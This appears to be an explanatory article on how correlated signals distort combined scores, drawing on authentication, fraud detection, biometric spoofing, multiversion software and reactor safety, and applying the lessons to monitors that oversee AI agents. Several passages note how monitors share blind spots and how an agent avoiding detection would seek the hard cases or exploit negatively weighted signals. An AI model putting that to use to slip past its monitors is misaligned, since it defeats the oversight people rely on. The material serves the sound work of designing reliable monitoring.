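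Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average. The proof applies to independent readings and a choice between two fixed possibilities.

That second condition is a problem during a session because the user can change. If the system kept adding, the total would be about −42 after a minute of good matches. An intruder who then took over would raise it by an average of 0.38 per frame, and would have about two minutes before it reached the upper limit. Decay avoids this by gradually reducing the weight of old evidence. It also lowers trust when no readings arrive, whereas Wald's total stays the same.

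A designer can instead restart the test from zero every time it accepts the user, but the 1% false-alarm rate then applies to each run. In the example, the owner needs about 14 frames on average to pass, so an hour at one frame a second contains roughly 250 runs. Even if the test stays within the 1% rate, it could lock out the owner two or three times an hour.

### Several signals, weighted by reliability

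Fridman and colleagues recorded 200 participants for at least 30 days each and trained classifiers on four kinds of behaviour: the text people typed, the apps they opened, the websites they visited and where they were. Each classifier labelled the user as "owner" or "intruder", using other participants' data to represent intruders. The system then combined these decisions, weighting each according to the classifier's past error rates.

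The weight of each vote is again a log likelihood ratio. Suppose the location classifier wrongly accepts 10% of intruders and wrongly rejects 5% of owners, which is close to what Fridman and colleagues measured for a single location reading. A vote against the user then has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 in favour of an intruder. The text classifier, after 30 minutes, accepted 16% of intruders and rejected 11% of owners, so its vote for the user has a ratio of 0.89/0.16, or about 5.6, in favour of the owner. If the two disagree in this way, the combined ratio is about 3 to 1 in favour of an intruder.

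After one minute of use, the combined system had an equal error rate of 5%, meaning that at one threshold it accepted 5% of intruders and rejected 5% of owners. The rate fell to 1% after 30 minutes. Location contributed most, although the system received only 3.5 location readings an hour, compared with 558 keystrokes.

Waiting 30 times as long helped surprisingly little. If the scores follow bell curves, about twice as much independent evidence is enough to cut the error rate from 5% to 1%. Fridman and colleagues explain that people use their phones in bursts, so a 30-minute window often contains about as many events as a one-minute window.

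Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing*, trained three language models on Android phone logs to judge network identities, the timing of battery changes and the surrounding Wi-Fi networks. Their system keeps each model's latest score until a new one replaces it, and measures how far the three scores together lie from the phone's normal behaviour. Trust falls from 100% at zero distance to 50% at the alarm threshold.

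The system raised false alarms on 12 of 2,041 normal log entries, or 0.59%, and caught all the anomalies that Lantzos and colleagues inserted. But all the data came from one phone, and the anomalies were events such as unknown network addresses and an app that drained the battery. No second person took over the phone. If a coworker picked it up from the owner's desk, the nearby Wi-Fi networks would stay the same, so these results give little evidence of how quickly the system would detect the new user.

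### Weights that depend on context

These weights, like those in the LinkedIn score, don't change with the circumstances. But even the owner's face matches poorly in the dark, so a poor match there should count for less than one in good light.

One solution is to measure the quality of each sample. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) describes a fingerprint system that combines two matching methods, one of which works better on blurred prints. If *Q* is the image quality from 0 to 1, that method gets a weight of 1 − *Q*/2 and the other gets *Q*/2. A perfect image gives them equal weights, while a quality of 0.2 gives 90% of the weight to the method that works better on blurred prints.

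Another solution is to learn a separate set of weights for each setting, using a light sensor and a microphone to recognise the setting. *Two-Dimensional Dynamic Fusion for Continuous Authentication* (Attrapadung, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2023) compares an existing method of this kind with a new one that uses the setting to choose which classifiers to run. The study used two face classifiers, one for frontal views and one for profiles, and a voice classifier. Background noise raised the voice classifier's equal error rate from 7.3% to 17.7%, and the frontal classifier's rose from 2.7% to 11.2% when the user turned to profile. The table gives equal error rates for the combined systems.

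| Method | Scores used | Face visible, quiet | Face visible, noisy | Profile, quiet | Profile, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Weights set by context | 3 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Best classifier for the context, one reading | 1 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Best classifier for the context, three readings | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

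Context weights slightly outperformed the plain sum in three of four settings. Reading the best classifier three times worked better than reading all three classifiers once, but this result probably overstates the benefit of repeated readings. The extra face readings came from separate pictures of the same person, often looking in different directions, whereas consecutive frames from a phone camera would be far more alike.

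Context weights also give an intruder a reason to change the context. If the system ignores the face in the dark, switching off the light removes the best evidence. Attrapadung and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a successful check within a limited time, so the phone eventually locks if it lacks good evidence. The system tries every classifier at least once before locking.

### Why successive readings are not fresh evidence

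If the owner turns to talk to someone, their face will match poorly in consecutive frames for the same reason. The lag-one correlation, *r*, measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it when the same person is at the device. In the simplest model, readings two steps apart have a correlation of *r*², readings three steps apart *r*³, and so on.

The average of *n* independent readings has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one reading. Correlation adds a term for every pair of readings, and over a long run the variance becomes

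$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+2r+2r^2+2r^3+\dots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The effective number of readings is therefore *n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). With a correlation of 0.9, a minute of readings taken once a second counts as 60 × 0.1/1.9, or about 3, independent readings.

A sequential test that ignores this reaches a decision far too soon. In the earlier example, five poor matches gave a ratio of 3⁵ = 243 and locked the device. If all five come from one turn of the head, the true ratio may be little more than 3. The test can also accept an intruder after a few nearly identical frames that happen to match the owner.

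If normally distributed readings each carry only a little evidence and have a correlation of 0.9, the running total is about 19 times too large. A reported likelihood ratio of 99 then corresponds to a true ratio of only about 1.3, and a test designed for a 1% error rate would be wrong about 44% of the time.

Penacho Riveiros, Barreau and Bastianello (2026), in *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio*, analyse the same effect in detectors for industrial machinery. They prove that correlation leaves the average of the summed log ratio unchanged but widens its spread. The total still drifts in the right direction, but it is more likely to hit the wrong limit first. In their case, a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 9.5 instead of 19, because their detector looks for changes in the size of fluctuations rather than in their average level.

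Raising the limits can bring the false-alarm rate back down, but it doesn't fully make up for ignoring the correlation. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) compares two tests for a shift in the average of correlated readings, both with the correct false-alarm rate. When the correlation is high, the test that ignores it detects far fewer shifts and places them less accurately.

The better remedy is to count only what each reading adds to the previous ones. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, point out that Wald's error limits don't require independent readings, provided the test uses the true joint likelihood ratio. They trained a neural network to estimate that ratio for video, allowing each frame to depend on a chosen number of earlier frames. A frame that repeats the last one then adds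 almost no evidence. On three video collections, including one of attempts to fool face recognition, their test was more accurate than the other classifiers they tried and needed fewer frames. The same correction matters for a monitor that scores every step of a long AI agent session, because neighbouring steps share most of their context.

The decay rule has a cruder protection, because its weights depend on elapsed time, not the number of frames. If the owner looks away for ten seconds, trust moves at most 20% of the way towards the poor reading, whether the camera takes one frame a second or thirty. At thirty frames a second, the uncorrected sequential test could reach five poor matches and lock the device in a sixth of a second.

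## What does correlation between signals do to a combined score?

Different signals that a system reads at the same moment can contain overlapping information, just as successive camera frames do. If five monitors evaluate one action, the correct combined score depends on how much new information each monitor adds to the other four.

### Double counting

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and each of five monitors gives a reading that is five times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one. If the monitors are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 5⁵ = 3,125. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 3,125 to 999, or a 76% probability of harm. If the monitors are copies of one another, the operator sees the same five readings, but the last four add no information. The posterior odds are then 5 to 999, or a 0.5% probability of harm.

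Most real sets of signals fall between these extremes. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. A different newspaper that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than the second copy, but worse than independent reporting.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, a source forms a view on a yes-or-no question and issues three reports. The view can be wrong, and each report can misstate it. Each report is right 65% of the time, but the correlation between the reports' errors varies. The last column below gives the probability that three agreeing reports are right if "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand.

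| Correlation between errors | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as the first, and the third adds less than a fifth as much.

Shao and colleagues also gave current language models the reports and the rules that had generated them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right, while Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three identical copies as about 2.9 independent reports. The rules specified which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated, information that an overseer of AI systems seldom has.

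A common cause leads to double counting because it makes signals flag the same harmless cases more often than multiplying their rates implies. Suppose 10% of harmless emails discuss passwords, and each of two monitors flags 90% of those emails and 10% of the rest. Each monitor then flags 18% of harmless emails. Multiplying those rates implies that both will flag 3.2% of harmless emails, but they will actually both flag 9%. If the monitors are independent on harmful emails, the multiplied likelihood ratio for a double flag is nearly three times too high. *ANCHOR* (2026), which concerns probability estimates by language models, proves a general version of this result and warns of the resulting overconfidence.

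The overconfidence can make a combined score worse than the individual signals. Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, simulated pairs of classifiers with different degrees of correlation and multiplied their probabilities. The combined result became more confident as the correlation rose, when it should have become less confident. A likely reason is that highly correlated classifiers rarely disagree, so they rarely offset each other the way independent ones sometimes do. At high correlations, the product scored worse than either classifier alone on a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

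Multiplying correlated signals as if they were independent also overstates reassurance. Suppose that when one monitor raises no alarm, the odds that an action is harmful fall by a factor of ten. If three independent monitors raise no alarm, the odds fall by a factor of a thousand, but if the three are copies of one monitor, they still fall only by a factor of ten.

### The effective number of signals

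The usual way to express the loss starts from an average of *n* scores. Each score has variance σ², and each pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

An average of independent scores would have the same variance if their number were

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of signals is the number of independent signals that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such equivalents for sources whose estimates have correlated errors.

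If the scores follow bell curves and are equally strong, the same factor corrects the double counting. The logarithm of the true combined likelihood ratio is the sum of the separate logarithms divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. For the five monitors that each gave a ratio of 5, the combined ratio is therefore 5 raised to the power of the effective number.

| Correlation | Effective number | Combined ratio | Probability of harm |
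|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3,125 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 314 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 87 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 15 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |

Here, a correlation of 0.1 between monitors cuts the probability of harm from 76% to 24%, although a correlation that small would look negligible in most studies. The errors accumulate because the calculation multiplies five ratios, and every monitor overlaps with four others.

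As *n* grows, the effective number of independent signals approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.39, the average that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured on one task, the ceiling is about 2.6. Five judges are then equivalent to 1.95 independent ones, nine to 2.18, and a thousand to 2.56.

The ceiling exists because every signal is equally correlated with every other. Camera frames a minute apart have little in common, so a longer wait does eventually bring new evidence. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, compares these two patterns for a vote among classifiers. If correlation fades from one classifier to the next, the vote just needs more classifiers to reach the same accuracy. If every pair is equally correlated, the random variation in the vote count grows as fast as the number of votes, so it never averages out. Zhu considers equal correlation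 more realistic for classifiers that a designer generates in the same way. It is probably also the better guide for monitors built from the same parent model.

The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. At a correlation of 0.3, it gives Shao and colleagues' three agreeing reports as equivalent to 1.88 independent ones, but the exact figure is 1.70.

### Joint misses

The effective number describes the noise in an average. An operator who uses one monitor as a backup for another needs to know something else, which is how often both miss the same harmful action. If each monitor misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

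$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

The rate at which two monitors both miss is the rate for independent monitors plus the extra overlap from correlation. If each monitor misses 10% of cases and they are independent, both miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.39, both miss 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09, or about 4.5%. The rate can be as high as 10%, if the monitors miss the same cases, or as low as zero, if each catches everything the other misses.

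Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the monitors are better. If two monitors each miss 1% of cases and their misses are independent, both miss 1 case in 10,000. With the same correlation of 0.39, both miss about 1 in 250, which is 40 times as many. A safety argument that multiplies small miss rates therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

Correlation can also look mild when one monitor is completely redundant. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and the second misses 1%, all of which the first also misses. The first monitor then adds nothing as a backup, but the correlation between their misses is only 0.30. It cannot be higher with these miss rates, because the second monitor catches most of the actions the first one misses. The two miss rates and the joint miss rate are easier to interpret than the correlation alone.

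If an alarm requires both monitors to flag an action, correlation makes alarms less reliable because the monitors raise more false alarms on the same actions. In the earlier example, where one action in 10,000 is harmful, 45% of alarms were real when the two monitors were independent. With a correlation of 0.39 between their misses and between their false alarms, only 2% are real, because the number of false alarms per million actions rises from 100 to about 4,000. The pair catches slightly more harmful actions, 85 out of 100 instead of 81, because the monitors also flag the same harmful actions more often.

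With three or more monitors, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and each pair misses 1% together, as independence predicts, all three could miss together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of harmful actions. Full independence would give 0.1%, so the true rate could be ten times higher even though every pairwise correlation is zero.

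*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading calls by language models, makes the same point about majority votes. If the calls had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time. The correlation between the calls was 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent calls. A pairwise correlation that high is enough to show that voting adds almost nothing to a single call, but at moderate correlations an overseer has to count directly how often the signals fail together.

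### When a correlated signal still helps

For equally strong signals, more correlation always makes the second one less useful. This is not true when one signal is weaker. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the strengths of two scores, meaning the gap between the average for bad cases and the average for good ones, in standard deviations. Assume that both scores follow bell curves and have the same correlation ρ among good cases as among bad ones. The squared strength of their best combination is

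$$D^2=d_1^2+\frac{(d_2-\rho d_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The second term is what the second score adds to the first. Because the scores are correlated, the first partly predicts the second. In bad cases the first score is higher by *d*₁ on average, so the predicted rise in the second is ρ*d*₁. The second score adds information only if its actual rise, *d*₂, differs from that prediction. The denominator is the variance in the second score that the first does not predict.

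The table shows the effect when the first signal has a strength of 1 and the second 0.5. By itself, the first signal detects 26% of bad cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Correlation | Added to squared strength | Weight on second signal, if first has 1 | Detection rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | −0.73 | 39% |

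At a correlation of 0.5, the second signal rises exactly as much as the first one predicts, so it adds nothing. At 0.8, it is as useful as an independent signal of the same strength, but it now helps by subtracting noise that the two scores share, so its weight is negative. For example, both scores might rise whenever an agent's task involves a lot of security vocabulary, and the second might respond to little else. Subtracting half the second score from the first would remove some of the effect of vocabulary and make the effect of harm clearer.

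A signal that is useless by itself can improve a combined score if it is correlated with another signal. *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance* (Bansal and Pepe, 2011) gives the example of a substance measured in a patient's blood at an earlier baseline and again now. The baseline may be useless by itself, but subtracting it from the current level gives the change, which may indicate disease much better than either reading. In the paper's simulations, adding a marker with an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, could raise the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.95 if its correlation with the first marker was 0.95. An overseer who kept only the signals that work well alone would discard such a marker.

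This gain is fragile because it depends on subtracting the right amount of the second signal. Suppose a designer measures a correlation of 0.8 and gives the second signal a weight of −0.5, but after deployment the correlation falls to 0.5. The pair then detects only 22% of bad cases, fewer than the first signal alone. Subtracting the second signal now removes real evidence of harm along with the shared noise, and adds the second signal's own noise. Correlations between monitors could easily shift when an AI system starts doing different tasks.

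Assuming the highest possible correlation doesn't solve the problem. Physicists face the same issue when they combine several measurements of one quantity. *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013) shows that negative weights appear only when correlations are so high that raising them further makes the combined result look more precise. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) therefore warns that assuming a correlation of 1 isn't always conservative, and that a wrong value can understate the uncertainty.

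Finding useful pairs also takes a lot of data. Bansal and Pepe tried two ways of choosing them from 100 markers, using data on 70 people with colon cancer and 70 without. One was to search only among the ten markers that worked best alone, and the other was to search every pair. With half the people used for training and half for testing, the top pair from the wider search beat the top pair from the narrower one in only 22% of repetitions. The wider search had more chances to find pairs that looked good by luck.

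When Bansal and Pepe enlarged the data fifty-fold, the wider search won 89% of the time. But they enlarged it by copying the same people with tiny random changes, so near-copies of one person probably ended up in both the training and the test data, which would exaggerate the improvement. An overseer of AI systems may have far fewer than 70 confirmed cases of misbehaviour to learn from.

A negative weight also lets an attacker make a harmful action look safer by raising the second score without raising the first.

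### Shared skill and shared error

Even conditionally independent monitors agree more often than chance, because they all respond to harm. If two such monitors each have a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.64 on a benchmark where half the actions are harmful. With the same monitors, it falls below 0.001 where only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. The correlation between raw verdicts is therefore a poor guide to whether one monitor can back up the other.

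The same effect appears in genetics. *Predictive modeling of schizophrenia from genomic data* reports 1,000 simulations, each with 10,000 people and two independent genetic variants that raised the risk of a disease. The variants were uncorrelated among people with the disease and among people without it, but correlated when the two groups were mixed. The correlation grew as the variants' links to the disease strengthened.

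An overseer has to compare each verdict with the correct answer to separate skill from error. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between those errors. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

A single correlation for all errors can still mislead, because it mixes misses with false alarms. For example, a test set might have 9,900 harmless actions and 100 harmful ones, with two monitors that each err on 10% of both kinds. Their false alarms are independent, so they share 99 of the 990 that each raises, but they miss the same 10 harmful actions.

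Across the whole test set, the correlation between the two monitors' errors is only 0.01, and the formula gives 1.98 effective monitors. Yet together they catch 90 harmful actions, the same as either one alone, while two independent monitors would catch 99. The overall correlation is low because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 and dominate the average.

The overseer therefore needs to measure correlation separately in good and bad cases, and a difference between them can be useful. Bansal and Pepe calculated the effect of combining two disease markers that each detected 18% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the markers were uncorrelated in both groups, the pair detected 28%. If they were uncorrelated among healthy people but had a correlation of 0.8 among patients, the pair detected 40%, because two high readings coincided only by chance in healthy people but regularly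 in patients. A plain weighted sum misses most of this benefit because it gives one very high reading the same score as two moderately high ones.

Even a correlation measured only on harmful actions can hide a shared blind spot. Suppose one unusual kind of attack makes up 2% of harmful actions, and two monitors miss it every time. They miss about 8% of other harmful actions, independently of each other. Each monitor then misses 10% overall, and the correlation between their misses is a modest 0.18. Both miss 2.7% of harmful actions. Adding a third monitor with the same blind spot reduces the share that all of them miss to 2.1%, but adding more such monitors can't bring it below 2%. The unusual attacks might also be the most damaging, and a test set of 100 harmful actions would contain only about two of them.

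## How have combined checks failed together?

Login checks could fail together once criminals began selling complete copies of people's online identities. A thief who has only a list of leaked passwords still has to get past the checks on IP address and browser settings. But the owner's computer holds or reveals the password, IP address and browser settings, so a single malware infection can supply them all.

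### Stolen login profiles

Login scoring depends on attackers not being able to routinely re-create their victims' profiles. In *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) identify this assumption and describe a business that breaks it. They gained access to an invitation-only Russian market and found about 262,000 profiles for sale, from 213 countries and territories. Most profiles combined stolen account data and cookies with details of the victim's browser. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and half the profiles cost $5 or less.

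The market also kept its profiles up to date. The median time between an infection and the latest update ranged from ten hours to four days, so owners who changed their passwords on an infected computer might have sent the thief the new ones. In a random sample of listings, the average profile contained more than 30 sets of account data. Campobasso and Allodi point out that a buyer could watch the victim's email for login codes, so the same infection could also help the buyer get past a site's request for extra proof.

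In the Lyon example, the familiar browser had a likelihood ratio of 1 in 30 and the home address 1 in 8 million. Multiplying them makes an attack look 240 million times less likely. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 attackers with the right password also has a working copy of the profile, and that this copy matches as often as the owner does. The true ratio can't be lower than 1 in 10,000, because at least that share of attackers looks just like the owner. Adding more matching features from the same computer doesn't change this limit.

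Simulated attacks on the LinkedIn login model show a milder version of the problem. Against attackers who knew only the password, the model's AUROC was 0.999. It fell to 0.985 when they also knew the victim's country, and to 0.924 when they had phished both the browser string and the IP address. These last attackers still logged in from a different address in the victim's country, often one with a bad reputation. A thief with a full profile and a clean address would probably have done better.

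In April 2023, an operation involving 17 countries shut down Genesis Market, a large shop for such profiles. It was offering the identities of over 2 million people at the time, according to Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023). Buyers could enter accounts without setting off checks for a new location, browser or operating system because "everything matches," as an analyst explained in The Record's *Genesis Market, one of world's largest platforms for cyber fraud*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* counts over 1.5 million infected computers and 80 million login credentials since March 2018.

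The profiles were cheap, and selling them was not especially lucrative for the market. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2023) estimates sales of up to about 700 profiles a day and total revenue of $540,000 to $715,000 over 161 days. The paper's conference slides identify the market as Genesis.

Police arrested 119 people, but closing one shop didn't stop the infections. *Tracking What Works* (2026) analyses 53,896 sets of data from infected computers, all of which one monitoring company observed between early June and mid-August 2025.

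Google responded by adding evidence that malware can't copy. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe how Chrome now creates a secret key inside a security chip for each login session. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if the browser proves it still has the key, so a stolen cookie soon stops working on any other computer. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" but give no figure. The feature became the default for business users of Chrome on Windows in May 2026, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

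The key protects an existing session. A thief who logs in with a stolen password starts a new session with a new key, so the site still has to judge that login by other means. Malware still running on the owner's computer may also be able to act through the genuine session.

### A baseline that moved

Stolen profiles make several signals miss the same attack, but signals can also raise false alarms together. In spring 2020, many card-fraud indicators wrongly flagged the same honest customers. Fraud tools often look for spending that breaks a customer's usual pattern, and Visa observed that almost all spending did so during the first lockdowns.

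An unfamiliar shop, an unusually large amount and a switch to online buying are each weak evidence of fraud. Together they are strong evidence if honest payments rarely show all three. Suppose each indicator normally appears in 5% of honest payments, independently of the others, so all three coincide in 1 payment in 8,000. A lockdown then changes the habits of half the customers, and each indicator appears in 50% of their payments. Each indicator becomes 5.5 times as common among honest payments overall, but the combination becomes 500 times as common.

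American Express was about to introduce a new fraud model when the Covid pandemic began. Tech Brew's *Amex's Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021) describes how stockpiling, online shopping and large purchases set off new alerts. Staff overrode the existing system by hand for certain types of transaction while the modelling team reworked the new one. The pandemic also slowed this work, because other companies had moved online and, according to staff, cloud computing capacity was so short that testing one idea could take a month. The rollout should have taken about three months but took nearly a year, reaching all 112 million cards in January 2021.

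A study of a large French bank gives error rates, which Tech Brew does not. In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) trained models on online card payments from 2018 and 2019 and tested them on later payments without retraining. Their main model, LightGBM, combines many decision trees and learned from both fraudulent and legitimate payments. They compared it with anomaly detectors, which learn only from legitimate payments and flag whatever differs. The table gives the AUROC for LightGBM and two of the eight detectors.

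| Model | Country A, 2018–19 | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, 2018–19 | Country B, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.900 | 0.665 | 0.935 | 0.755 |
| Distance to similar honest payments | 0.689 | 0.556 | 0.659 | 0.493 |
| ECOD, which looks for extreme values | 0.622 | 0.625 | 0.540 | 0.516 |

Anomaly detectors don't depend on old examples, so in theory they should cope better with new kinds of fraud, provided that only the criminals change their behaviour. When honest customers changed theirs too, the detector in the second row became little better than chance. ECOD held steady, but it had been weak from the start.

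The fall in AUROC understates the practical damage. Average precision (roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over detection rates) fell from 19% to 0.3% for LightGBM in country A and from 35% to 3% in country B. Average precision also depends on how common fraud is, which the bank kept confidential. The pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the two periods came from separate data sets and fraudsters had two years to change their methods.

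Thimonier and colleagues also checked whether ECOD could catch frauds that LightGBM missed in country A. Of all the frauds, 3% were caught only by ECOD and 20% only by LightGBM, and LightGBM also caught 89% of the frauds that ECOD caught. These figures imply that both models missed about half of all frauds. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only 37%. Models that learn in quite different ways can still miss the same frauds, here probably those that resemble ordinary purchases.

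The pandemic disrupted more than fraud detection. About 35% of banks surveyed in August 2020 said it had harmed their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered models for all purposes and didn't measure the size of the harm. Bholat and colleagues also warn that banks buying the same model from an outside supplier could put the whole financial system at risk.

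The remedy was more frequent checking and retraining. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concludes that banks need continuous monitoring instead of occasional validation. Monitoring helps only after the baseline has started to shift, and a bank needs some confirmed outcomes to tell a rise in fraud from a rise in unusual but honest spending.

### One fake trait among several

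If a system checks both a face and a fingerprint and adds the two scores, a very good match on one can make up for a poor match on the other, so an impostor may not have to fake both.

Early tests of this weakness assumed a perfect fake, whose scores look just like the owner's. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012) used actual fake faces and fingerprints in *Security Evaluation of Biometric Authentication Systems under Real Spoofing Attacks*. They confirmed that faking one trait could be enough to deceive a system that combined the two. They also found that assuming a perfect fake could be too pessimistic, because actual fakes often scored lower than the genuine trait.

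A calculation shows why good fusion can leave a system exposed. Suppose fingerprint scores separate owners from strangers by five standard deviations and face scores by two. The scores follow bell curves and are conditionally independent, and each system in the table accepts 1 stranger in 10,000. The impostor has a perfect copy of the owner's fingerprint but does not try to imitate the face.

| Rule | Owners rejected | Impostors with a fake fingerprint accepted |
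|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint alone | 10% | 90% |
| Best weighted sum of both scores | 5% | 82% |
| Fingerprint and face must each pass | 26% | 10% |

The weighted sum is the best rule against ordinary strangers, and it halves the number of rejected owners. It does so by giving most of the weight to the fingerprint, so adding the face barely hinders someone who can fake a fingerprint. Requiring both traits to pass blocks most of these impostors, but it also turns away a quarter of the owners. (The face check here accepts 10% of strangers, and a stricter one would reject even more owners.)

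Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of Multimodal Biometric Fusion Methods against Spoof Attacks*, proposed adjusting the rule for combining biometric traits to account for how hard each trait is to fake. In their tests, this resisted fakes better than the usual rules. But it requires an estimate of how often attackers will fake each trait, and records of ordinary strangers cannot provide one. An overseer of AI systems has the same difficulty if one highly weighted monitor is easy to fool.

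### Knight and Leveson's programs

Attackers caused the failures in the biometric tests, but signals can fail together without anyone trying to defeat them. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. They expected the teams' mistakes to be independent, so that most versions would rarely be wrong at once.

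Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

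Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Voting still reduced failures 19-fold, from about 700 in a million for an average version to about 37 in a million, on average, for a majority vote of three versions. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded that reliability estimates for such systems must allow for dependent errors.

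In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors in a difficult part of the problem. Others had made apparently unrelated errors that the same unusual inputs happened to expose. The researchers judged that small changes to the working conditions, such as using different programming languages, would have done little to prevent these shared failures.

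Eckhardt and Lee had already given a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two independently written versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

$$E[\theta^2]=\left(E[\theta]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

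The first term is the rate that independence predicts, and the second is the variation in difficulty. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, each version fails on half of those, and no version fails on anything else. Each version then fails 1% of the time. Two versions fail together 0.5% of the time, 50 times the 0.01% that independence predicts. The only common cause is that some inputs are harder than others, since the teams didn't copy each other.

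By the same reasoning, two companies could build AI monitors without any contact, and both might still miss harm that unfolds over many innocent-looking steps. But the 19-fold gain from voting doesn't carry over to monitors. It comes from student programs doing one task on random inputs, whereas an agent trying to avoid detection would look for the hard cases.

### Reactor safety and the beta factor

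Nuclear engineers have to estimate how often backup equipment fails along with the equipment it backs up. In 1975, Karl Fleming proposed a simple method, now called the beta-factor model, which treats a fixed share β of each component's failures as common to all the components in a group. If a component fails on demand with probability *Q*, the probability that two identical ones both fail is approximately

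$$P(\text{both fail})=\left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2+\beta Q$$

The bracketed term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and βQ covers failures with a common cause. If each component fails once in 1,000 demands, two independent components would both fail once in a million. With a β of 10%, both components fail about once in 10,000 demands, and nearly all of those double failures have a common cause. Adding a third identical component makes almost no difference, because in this model a common cause disables it too.

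For rare failures, β nearly equals the correlation in the earlier formula for joint misses. Engineers estimate it from failure records by separating events with a shared cause from the rest. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1988) lists values for reactor components that average about 10%. They range from 3% for some pumps to 22% for one type of safety valve. The value for the circuit breakers that shut down a reactor is 19%.

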